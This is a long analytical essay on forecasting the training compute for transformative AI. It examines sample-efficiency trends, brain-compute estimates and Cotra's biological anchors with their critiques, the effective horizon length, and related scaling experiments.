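If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached the median by about the end of 2021. But GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a thirtieth of that amount, if the rumoured figure is right. Carey had warned that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, because the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

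AI systems also learn more slowly than people, and Carey tried to allow for this. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which is nearly 300 years of play at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for 300 years instead of 18 takes 16 times as much compute, which would have delayed the milestone by only 14 months.

The adjustment is probably too small, because it compares practice at Go with an entire childhood. If a Go professional needs 20,000 hours of practice, as Brockman supposed for Dota 2, then AlphaGo Zero needed 125 times as much, not 16. Carey also thought general intelligence should take more examples than Go. On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the game. The original AlphaGo, which learned from 160,000 human games, needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero.

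### How quickly the need for experience fell

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) measured how fast it was improving by fixing a score on a task and using published training curves to find how many steps each new algorithm took to reach it. The tasks were playing 57 Atari video games and making simulated robots run, walk or balance.

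On Atari, the best algorithm's sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. On robot tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the network received the exact positions of the robot's parts, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. At the Atari rates, closing OpenAI Five's 20,000-fold gap with a human professional would take 12 to 21 years.

Researchers also used more experience over the same years. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. (Dorner gives the lower figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at 60 frames per second take 38.6 days.) Record scores rose about twice as fast as scores for systems limited to 200 million frames, so roughly half of the apparent progress came from more experience.

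These doubling times are an unreliable basis for forecasts. Some of the gains came from adjusting old algorithms to use less data, which may be hard to repeat. One team made an existing Atari algorithm over ten times more data-efficient this way, but this required 32 times as much computation per step. The trends also can't continue for long. Dorner calculates that if the trend for a simulated walking robot continued, the robot would need only a single step of experience to learn within six and a half years.

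Nearly all the improvements came from methods that can learn from the same experience repeatedly, which OpenAI Five's method did badly. These methods need less experience partly because they do more computation on each piece of it, so needing less experience does not necessarily lower the cost by the same proportion.

### Exchanging computation for experience

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) measured this exchange. In value-based RL, a network learns to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, and the program favours actions with high predictions. It stores past steps and learns from them again. A developer can therefore use extra compute to train a larger network or to make more updates per step of experience.

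With N for the size of the network, σ for the number of updates per step and D for the steps needed to reach a given score, the researchers use

compute ∝ σ × N × D,
D ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β,

where the remaining symbols are constants fitted to each task. A larger network or more updates reduce the experience needed, but never below D_min. Suppose that doubling the network cuts D by a fifth. Total compute then rises by 60%, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. This is a bad bargain in a fast simulator and a good one on a robot that breaks.

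The experiments used simulated robots, networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide, and one to eight updates per step. For a given amount of compute, raising network size and the number of updates together needed the least experience. Raising only the number of updates took 26% more experience on average, and raising only network size took 11% more. Many combinations did nearly as well as the best one. The equation's predictions of D were off by 18% on average for settings outside the range used to fit it.

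Small networks also got worse when they learned from large batches of stored steps. A value-based network's learning targets depend partly on its own predictions about what comes next. In a small network, correcting the prediction for one situation disturbs the predictions for others, which makes the targets worse. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a separate network to copy the main network's targets. Enlarging this second network helped much less than enlarging the main one, which suggests that poor targets were the problem.

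The equations mean that the experience needed depends on both the task and how much compute the developer uses on each step. But the constants differ from task to task, and nobody has measured them for anything like a general worker.

### From games to open-ended work

OpenAI could collect 250 years of play per day because it ran a huge number of copies of the game at once. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any continuous contest between two teams that a developer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Running a company does not meet that condition. Simulation can sometimes replace practice in the physical world. OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation, and the hand then turned a real block, but the task was short and its physics were well understood.

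Even for Dota 2, running the simulator cost as much as running the network. Dewey assumes that simulation will cost little compared with running the model. This is more plausible for very large models, because the cost of simulating each game step stays the same as the network grows.

Games also make success easy to score. The rules of Go decide who has won, and AlphaGo Zero needed no other reward. In Dota 2, a win comes only after about 20,000 actions, so OpenAI's staff used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues considered these added rewards important to the result. Choosing such rewards would be much harder for scientific research, where even experts disagree about which intermediate results are worth having.

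All this practice produced a narrow skill. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and fixed scripts bought its items. When OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25, OpenAI Five's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but not professional level in time for the championship match. Adding up thousands of years of practice for every task in the economy would give an enormous estimate, but it would assume that learning one task doesn't help with the next.

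A person who starts playing Dota 2 can already read, plan and recognise a threat, and the 20,000 hours of practice exclude the years spent learning those skills. OpenAI Five started with random parameters, so the 20,000-fold gap reflects both its slow learning method and its lack of prior knowledge. The game runs alone don't show how much each contributes.

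## How do forecasters use brains and evolution to guess the size of the job?

A person who starts playing Dota 2 already has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and trained during childhood. Forecasters treat that brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce a general intelligence, and they try to estimate how much. Epoch AI notes that the answer depends on what counts as the brain's training. It could be a few decades of learning in one person's brain, or the more than half a billion years since the first neurons, counting every animal with a nervous system.

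Cotra calls such quantities biological anchors and considers six hypotheses about which one to start from. Five of them depend on how fast the human brain computes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### How fast the brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

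His main method counts signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which connect to one another at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks that a neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated:

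low end: 10^13 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
high end: 10^15 signals per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He expects learning to fit within that range too, though he is less sure. The brain has other ways of signalling, such as slow chemical messengers and local electric fields, but most are slower or less precise than ordinary firing, so he doubts they add much.

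Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares this range with the results of other methods. One method starts from an image-recognition network that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that fully human-level recognition would need 100 times as much, and that the brain does it with 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, though he describes the percentages as very made-up.

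Neural-network models of the retina give a much higher estimate, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, but the retina is an unusually specialised tissue and the models may be wasteful. Because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. Carlsmith treats this as only a rough ceiling for the brain, which may not work by operations of that kind.

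Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. The count shows how many are enough, but a better engineer might use far fewer. He also warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

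### From a brain to a model

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and she sets F, a transformative model's computation per subjective second, ten times higher. The factor of ten allows for network designs being less efficient than the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, so Cotra's factor is at the low end of his range.

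Cotra estimates the number of parameters, P, from how existing networks use theirs. Common designs perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She expects a model working at human speed to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. Synapses carry signals at roughly that rate, people read about four words a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The logarithmic midpoint is 10, but developers have a reason to prefer a smaller P, which reduces the data needed. She therefore divides F by about 30 instead, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.

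A plain language model does not quite fit this ratio. It performs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a person reads about five tokens a second, which makes only 10 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. With F fixed at 10^16, P would then be 10^15, and the model would need about 2.6 times as much data. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's compute. Because P scales with F, Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude becomes a range of about seven in training compute at Cotra's usual exponent of 0.8.

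### Six hypotheses

Cotra gives each hypothesis a weight, which is her probability that it best describes the minimum compute needed with the algorithms of 2020.

| Hypothesis | What it starts from | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
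| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous activity since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | more than evolution | 10% |

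The lifetime calculation resembles Carey's estimate for 18 years of childhood, but Carey's median for the brain was 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times higher than Cotra's. Cotra multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, and gets 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. She then raises the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, mainly because networks learn so slowly. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for more than 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some knowledge of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. Christiano had also found that human products take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as natural ones, and Cotra thinks training a model is more like manufacturing than like running one. She then rules out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which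 raises the median to 10^28.

The three brain-sized hypotheses use the values of F and P above and differ only in the effective horizon length H, the wait for useful feedback. Within each hypothesis, Cotra treats every factor of ten in H as equally likely. She regards the long horizon as a cautious default because a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution needed whole generations to select for that ability. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expects developers to find ways to shorten the wait.

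The genome hypothesis assumes that evolution searched through possible genomes rather than possible brains. Genomes are far smaller and contain the instructions for growing brains. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which comes to 750 million bytes. Cotra uses that number for P, keeps F at 10^16 and assumes that one data point lasts about five subjective years. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP then implies about 2 billion data points, or two to three per parameter.

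Taken literally, this hypothesis would require a network that performs over ten million FLOP per parameter per second, whereas the designs behind Cotra's brain-sized estimates perform at most about a thousand. She doubts that researchers could design such a network quickly. She finds it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long waits for feedback. But the hypothesis also implies that a model able to pick up new video games would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had produced one, so she gives the hypothesis a 10% weight.

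### All of evolution

For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra estimates the computation in every nervous system since neurons appeared, roughly 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. Most of the animals alive at any time are tiny. Nematode worms alone number around 10^21, and each has a nervous system that performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than all the human brains alive today. The total is

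10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Some retellings give 10^45 instead. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) explain that this figure comes from Ege Erdil, who took the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into operations using the minimum energy per operation that physics allows. Living things are much less efficient. When Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy per operation of the human body, they got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and with the brain's they got 6 × 10^40, both close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is encouraging but not independent of her assumptions, because the conversion needs an estimate of how much computation the brain does.

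Other critics think 10^41 FLOP is too low. Cotra leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and Ahuja and Schmidt list one proposal, simulating the whole Earth at the molecular level, that would take 10^60 FLOP. Erdil raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude to account for luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history may understate how many attempts it usually takes.

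There are better reasons to think that developers would need much less computation than evolution did. If evolution used 10^25 FLOP/s, AlphaStar's entire training run took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first animals with neurons could. Natural selection also wasted computation. Population size depended on the food supply, not on how many animals a search for intelligence required, and an animal's survival was a very noisy measure of its abilities. Cotra accepts these points but leaves the median at 10^41 FLOP, partly to make up for things she may have missed.

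She sets the weights by working down from this figure. She thinks there is a 90% chance that evolution's total or less would be enough, and says she could understand someone choosing 75% but not 50%. She gives an 80% chance to the long horizon or anything needing less compute, though she could see a case for one third. The three hypotheses that need the least compute get 35% between them. These weights are judgements rather than calculations, and the range she considers defensible for the long horizon is wide enough to change the forecast a great deal.

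### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Some of the hypotheses, as first calculated, gave a fair chance that an amount of compute companies could already buy would be enough. Cotra thought that if so little were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She therefore removed all the probability below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and none above 10^27. Between those points, the share she removed fell steadily with each factor of ten, reaching half at 10^25 FLOP. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon hypothesis about 10%, while the others lost less than 5%.

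Cotra later describes this as almost a twofold update against the lifetime hypothesis. But a 30% loss of probability is only about a 1.4-fold reduction, so the rest must come from her other evidence.

The argument for the cut is good at the bottom of the range but weak in the middle. By July 2020, companies had trained several models with about 10^23 FLOP, and none had transformed the economy. Nobody had published a run close to 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^27, which would have cost $10 billion at Cotra's price. Above GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the argument relies on the fact that companies hadn't tried larger runs, and it works only if they would have recognised in advance that such a run would be profitable.

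GPT-4 is a reason to doubt that they would have. If it used the rumoured 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its compute would have cost $200 million at Cotra's 2020 price, which several companies could have paid. A language model on that scale turned out to be well worth building, though GPT-4 also benefited from three more years of research. So the fact that companies had not tried a larger run by 2020 was poor evidence about what one would achieve. The conclusion was still right for that amount of compute, since GPT-4 did not make the world economy grow ten times faster.

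The step has little effect on the overall forecast. Undoing it would raise the lifetime weight from 5% to about 7% and the short-horizon weight from 20% to about 22%. It matters much more to anyone who believes the lifetime hypothesis.

### The case for a single lifetime

Cotra also doubts the lifetime hypothesis because it doesn't fit how networks learn. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^27 FLOP covers only 10^11 seconds of experience. Even if every second counted as a data point, a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would get one data point for every 3,000 parameters. GPT-3 had nearly two tokens per parameter. For the hypothesis to hold, a much smaller model would have to be enough, or researchers would have to find a way for networks to learn far more efficiently.

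Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people can understand this algorithm and will eventually discover it. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions. But if they hold, he argues, the data requirements of today's networks are no guide to those of the new algorithm, which should learn from about as little experience as people do. The affordability argument also fails, because a company can't profit from an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

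Byrnes also rejects the thousandfold increase. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into computer operations, so in Byrnes's view a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true factor to be well below 1, because a programmer who understands an algorithm rarely needs to simulate the hardware that runs it. His example is a ring of 30 neurons with a wave of activity circling it. A simulation would have to track every neuron and connection, but one line of code that calculates a sine wave could produce the same rhythm.

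At Cotra's price, 10^24 FLOP costs $10 million and 10^27 costs $10 billion, so the disagreement over this factor changes the estimated cost a thousandfold. The double-counting charge is a fair criticism of her comparison with manufacturing if the new algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain. But it doesn't apply to her evidence from GPT-3 and AlphaStar, which concerns how much experience a network needs, not how many operations it takes to imitate a neuron. Byrnes dismisses that evidence only by assuming a different algorithm.

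A commenter on Byrnes's essay made much the same point, agreeing that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but asking why anyone should believe the assumptions. Byrnes replied that he was defending only the inference. Cotra was estimating what researchers could do with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work, and Byrnes acknowledges that she explicitly set his scenario aside. The two estimates are therefore compatible. If someone discovers a brain-like algorithm, it would count in her framework as a sudden and very large improvement in algorithms. Byrnes estimates a more than 25% chance that, within ten years of the discovery, developers could train transformative AI this way for under $10 million.

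Other commenters questioned how long such a run would take. A child learns from one stream of experience, and 30 years of it would take 30 years at human speed. Networks avoid this by learning from thousands of copies at once. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner could also learn partly in parallel, with one copy reading about trucks while another builds sandcastles, but some subjects have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation.

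### Comparing animals and networks by compute

Jacob Cannell also reaches an estimate close to the lifetime hypothesis, but without assuming a new kind of algorithm. He argues that the abilities of an efficient learner, whether brain or network, depend mostly on the total computation it performs while learning. For an animal, that total is its brain's speed multiplied by the time it takes to mature. He estimates about 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a person. His human figure is ten times Cotra's unadjusted one because he thinks ordinary chips would waste much of their computation on connections that are inactive at any given moment.

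In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Cannell added that successful learners seem to take in roughly as much data as they can store, or somewhat more. By his count, an adult brain can store about 10^15 bits and has received 10^16 bits through the eyes by age 30, while Chinchilla can store about 2 × 10^12 bits and was trained on 10^13. If this rule holds for larger models, a brain-sized network would not need the enormous amounts of data in Cotra's estimates.

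Cannell sees no sign of a special design in the human brain. It looks like an enlarged primate brain, and our ancestors split from other apes too recently for evolution to have invented much new. In his account, people are exceptional because they have large brains, long childhoods and language, which lets them learn from earlier generations. On this basis, in 2022, he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

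AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five don't fit Cannell's rule well, because both used more compute than a raven but could only play one game each. Cannell replies that generality takes compute of its own and that compute only limits what a system can do. If compute is only a limit, a system with much less of it than a brain is unlikely to match that brain, but a system with as much may still fall short, which makes his claim considerably weaker. The ranking is also partly subjective, since Cannell chose the 17 brains, brain regions and networks and ordered them by his own judgement. It is hard to say, for example, whether a program that writes essays but can't find food is more or less intelligent than a cat.

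### Many lifetimes

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed Cotra's draft for Open Philanthropy, objected to her combining her hypotheses by taking a weighted average of six probability distributions. Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, argues that all six are estimates of the same quantity, and that statisticians multiply the distributions together when they have several uncertain measurements of one quantity.

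The way forecasters combine hypotheses can greatly change the estimate. Suppose one hypothesis centers on 10^31 FLOP and another on 10^38, with equal, bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the two distributions gives a peak near each figure, while multiplying them gives a single peak near 3 × 10^34, which is not especially likely under either hypothesis.

Cotra's method seems right for the hypotheses as she defines them. They are competing accounts of how training would work, and the typical delay before feedback can't be both half a minute and a year. If one account is false, its figure should not pull the answer towards it. But averaging also means that the result reflects her uncertainty about which account is true as much as any evidence. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude,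 and argues that the report should not make anyone much more certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

Roodman prefers a single model with two levels of training. At the inner level, one network learns as an animal does while growing up, and the length of a lifetime limits how much training this can take. The outer level is the search for a better design of learner, which evolution carried out in nature and AI researchers carry out by trying different networks and settings. The total compute is then the compute for one lifetime multiplied by the number of designs tried.

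The lifetime and evolution hypotheses are two ends of one scale, the number of lifetime-length trials needed. In Cotra's figures, a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, so evolution's 10^41 FLOP equals 10^17 lifetimes. A thousand trials would take 10^27 FLOP, the same as her lifetime estimate after the thousandfold increase. The main unknown is how many full-length trials researchers need. They have an advantage over evolution because they can test designs on small models first. Byrnes expects one or two full-length trials to be enough, and points out that OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-3 at full size only once.

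OpenAI Five's original run used about five times as much compute as Rerun. That factor understates the compute needed to find a design, because OpenAI started with a learning method that other researchers had developed over decades.

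## How does delayed feedback raise the cost?

Cotra's three brain-sized hypotheses differ only in the effective horizon length, H, but her median estimates of training compute range from 10^31 FLOP for the shortest range of H to 10^38 FLOP for the longest. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

### From seconds to years

H is the average subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model. A network that completes sentences gets feedback on each word, after about a third of a subjective second. A network that writes novels and is graded only on the finished book might work for a subjective year before it gets any feedback. For the same number of data points, the computer has to run the second network for about a hundred million times as much subjective time.

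Cotra's formula for training compute is F × H × K × P^α, so the compute needed to train a given network is proportional to H. Raising H from one second to one year multiplies the compute by 3 × 10^7, and raising it to 32 years multiplies it by 10^9. With the values of K and α from her video-game example, training a brain-sized network would take 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP at one second per data point and 2 × 10^38 FLOP at one year.

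In the definition that AI Futures Project quotes from Cotra, H grows with delay, but also when rewards are rare or noisy and when the most important situations seldom come up. A hand of poker takes a minute or two, but luck decides so many hands that it takes a lot of them during training to tell whether a change of strategy helped. The effective horizon can therefore be much longer than the task.

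### Cotra's case for long horizons

Cotra expects short horizons to be enough for a good deal of paid work, probably more than 5% by value. Her examples include customer service, routine coding, booking appointments, copy-editing and repetitive factory work. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, and the model gets feedback even sooner on much of what it has to learn, such as writing sensible English.

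Cotra doubts that such models could make the economy grow ten times faster. A single model could do that by replacing workers across much of the economy, or by speeding up research on some other powerful technology. Either way, she argues, it would have to learn new things about as efficiently as a person does, because workers learn new skills on the job and researchers have to absorb ideas that nobody had when the model was trained. The standard method for adjusting a network's parameters is far less efficient and has not improved dramatically in decades, so she thinks researchers are unlikely to design a good enough replacement by hand. They would instead have to use meta-learning, in which training produces a network with its own, better way of learning.

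To train such a network, a developer must be able to tell which of two similar networks learns better. Cotra bases her estimate of how long this takes on evolution, which she thinks improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. An average generation lasted months or years, so she uses months or years as the default for H. Her claim is that each comparison might take as long as a generation, not that training would need as much computation as evolution did.

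The analogy is open to doubt because natural selection could compare animals only by how well they survived and reproduced. A developer can score a network after an hour on an unfamiliar game, as Cotra assumes in her video-game example. Year-long tests would be necessary only if learning a job over a year takes abilities that an hour-long test doesn't reveal. That may well be true, but generation times are weak evidence for it.

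Cotra describes a possible long-horizon training run in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The copies would have to run much faster than people. Fitting three subjective years into five hours, for example, would mean running at about 5,000 times human speed, which would leave little opportunity for people to take part.

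### How the wait might shrink

Cotra also gives several reasons why developers might not have to wait so long. One is that people can judge an action before its consequences arrive. Adults praise children for doing homework and brushing their teeth, though the benefits come years later. A developer can similarly reward a model for actions that experts approve of, or train it to imitate what experts do. Such training is especially cheap if a small network can learn to predict the experts' approval and then supply most of the feedback for training a much larger one. But this approach works only where people know which actions lead to good results.

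A developer could also build long pieces of thinking out of short ones. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a series of small steps, such as estimating what the company is worth. The developer could train a model on the steps, let it chain many of them together, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way, by imitating the results of its own search.

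Skills learned on short tasks may also work on longer ones. A network that has learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers might apply them to much larger ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence from language models trained on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Longer tasks were harder to train on, because the model had more chances to make mistakes and it was harder to work out which decisions had mattered. Combining several steps into one action, or dividing the goal into subgoals, made training more stable and improved the results. Models trained on shorter tasks could often complete longer, harder ones without more training. But all of these tasks are very short compared with a year's work.

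Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines a simulated body with many joints that earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is difficult but gets quick feedback, while learning to go left has a long wait but is easy. If N data points last one step each and M last 10,000, the average is

H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

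With a million short data points and 100 long ones, H is only about two steps. Cotra thinks something like this happened with OpenAI Five. By her account, it beat human players even though its horizon was about two minutes, far less than a full game. Its excellent short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Some jobs also have short episodes. A venture capitalist studies one company after another and decides whether to invest in each. The results may take years, but a model doing this job would have to run only while it made each decision. Cotra expects simulating the consequences to cost much less than running the model. For Dota 2, by contrast, running the game cost as much as choosing the actions.

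Cotra thinks developers would need a lot of infrastructure and experience to take full advantage of these possibilities. She finds it more plausible that they could reduce H to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves out this gradual change, as she acknowledges, so its estimates for later years are probably too high on this point.

### Mixing short and long tasks

A general worker would need skills that develop over many timescales, from grammar to running a project. Cotra describes three views of how these timescales might average out. If predicting text and other data teaches a model most of what it needs, H stays close to the shortest timescale. If even 1% of the data must come from tasks that take years, those tasks account for nearly all the cost. For instance, if 1% of data points last 32 years, H is already about four months.

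Her third view is a model in which the need for data falls off steadily as tasks get longer. A share q of the data points goes to tasks lasting one second, the same share q of the remainder goes to tasks lasting ten seconds, and so on by factors of ten. Whatever remains after nine steps goes to tasks lasting 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The effective horizon length is the average,

H = Σ q(1 − q)^i × 10^i + (1 − q)^9 × 10^9, summed over i = 0 to 8.

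For q = 0.8 the terms are

0.8 + 1.6 + 3.2 + … + 204.8 + 512 = 921 seconds,

or about 15 minutes. For q = 0.2 they are

0.2 + 1.6 + 12.8 + … + 3,355,443 + 134,217,728 = 1.38 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 4.4 years. Between these two values of q, the cost of training changes by a factor of 150,000.

| q | Effective horizon length | Share of data points lasting 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 1 in 7 |
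| 0.5 | 25 days | 1 in 500 |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion |

The result is so sensitive to q because each timescale is ten times longer than the last but has only (1 − q) times as much data, so its contribution to the average is 10 × (1 − q) times as large. At q = 0.9 that factor is 1, and every timescale contributes about equally. At any lower q, the longest tasks contribute the most, so the result also depends on the maximum task length. With q = 0.2, lowering that maximum from 32 years to about three reduces H from 4.4 years to under seven months.

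Training can also include a large number of very long tasks even when the average is short. By the earlier hand calculation, a brain-sized network needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points. At q = 0.8, about 330 million of them would each last 32 subjective years, even though H is only 15 minutes. Someone would have to provide or simulate all of these tasks.

Nobody has measured q for any realistic job. Cotra initially believed that long tasks would dominate but became very uncertain. She thinks differing intuitions about this explain much of the disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive. Her forecast divides horizons into short (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium (1,000 to 10^6 seconds), and long (up to 10^9 seconds). She writes that the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but its stated median of one year and width of three orders of magnitude imply a start at 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

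### An experiment on delay

In their study of scaling laws for RL, Hilton and colleagues also tested part of this theory. They called their compute-based measure of a network's skill intrinsic performance. After an initial phase of training, they could fit the results for every game, and for digit recognition, with

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E,

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps in the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If E is very large, performance depends only on the size of the network, and if N is very large, it depends only on experience.

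The equation suggests that a larger network can replace only a limited amount of experience. On the hard version of StarPilot, an infinitely large network would still need about half as many steps as the largest one in the experiment to reach the same score. A person can reach a score of 20 after a few rounds of a slowed-down version, while the infinitely large network would need 18 million steps, about 10,000 times as much experience. For Dota 2, the researchers roughly estimate the gap at 100 to 1,000 times. As with OpenAI Five, part of the gap in each game comes from people's prior knowledge.

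To study delay on its own, the researchers used the handwritten digits. At each step the network saw a random digit and earned a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Since the digits were unrelated, the best rule would have credited each reward only to the answer that earned it. The researchers instead credited each reward to earlier answers as well, over a window of about h steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. With a long window, whether the network became more or less likely to call a certain shape a 7 depended partly on whether it named many later, unrelated digits correctly.

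This added noise to every change in the parameters. Hilton and colleagues show mathematically that the variance of the changes has a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows almost in proportion to h. A training program can cancel extra noise by averaging over more examples, so the number of examples needed should be

examples = a + b × h,

where a and b depend on the network and the target score. The researchers counted how many examples each network needed to name 99% of the digits correctly, and the results lay close to straight lines. The fit was worse for large networks and short windows. At the shortest windows, increasing h even reduced the number of examples needed, which the researchers suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

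A longer window mostly raised the amount of training needed at every network size, with less effect on how fast that amount grew with size. This partly supports Cotra's decision to treat H as a separate multiplier and leave α unchanged. However, the best network size grew as a power of compute, and the exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256. Hilton and colleagues attribute at least some of this drop to the larger networks not having trained for long enough at long windows. If the drop were real, α would rise from 0.25 to 0.53. Extrapolated from the experiment's largest network (16 million parameters) to a brain-sized one, that increase would multiply the compute needed for a long horizon by another factor of about 100.

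The fixed part of the equation, a, weakens the effect of a longer window. If a is 100 times b, lengthening the window from 1 step to 10 raises the number of examples needed by only 9%. The number of examples becomes proportional to h only once b × h is much larger than a, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in realistic tasks. Cotra avoids this problem by defining H as whatever the need for data is proportional to, but as a result a forecaster can't determine H from the length of a task alone.

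The experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The digits arrived at random whatever the network answered, so it never had to discover a long sequence of actions before it could earn a reward. The longest window was 256 steps, while a year has more than 30 million seconds. Tasks can also need different amounts of data for reasons other than delay. Hilton and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks needed about 20 times as much training to predict small images as to predict text, with immediate feedback in both cases. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* accepts that data requirements probably grow in proportion to model size, but questions Cotra's multiplier for horizon length.

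### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes a measure with a confusingly similar name, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates those times to the model's successes and failures on the same tasks.

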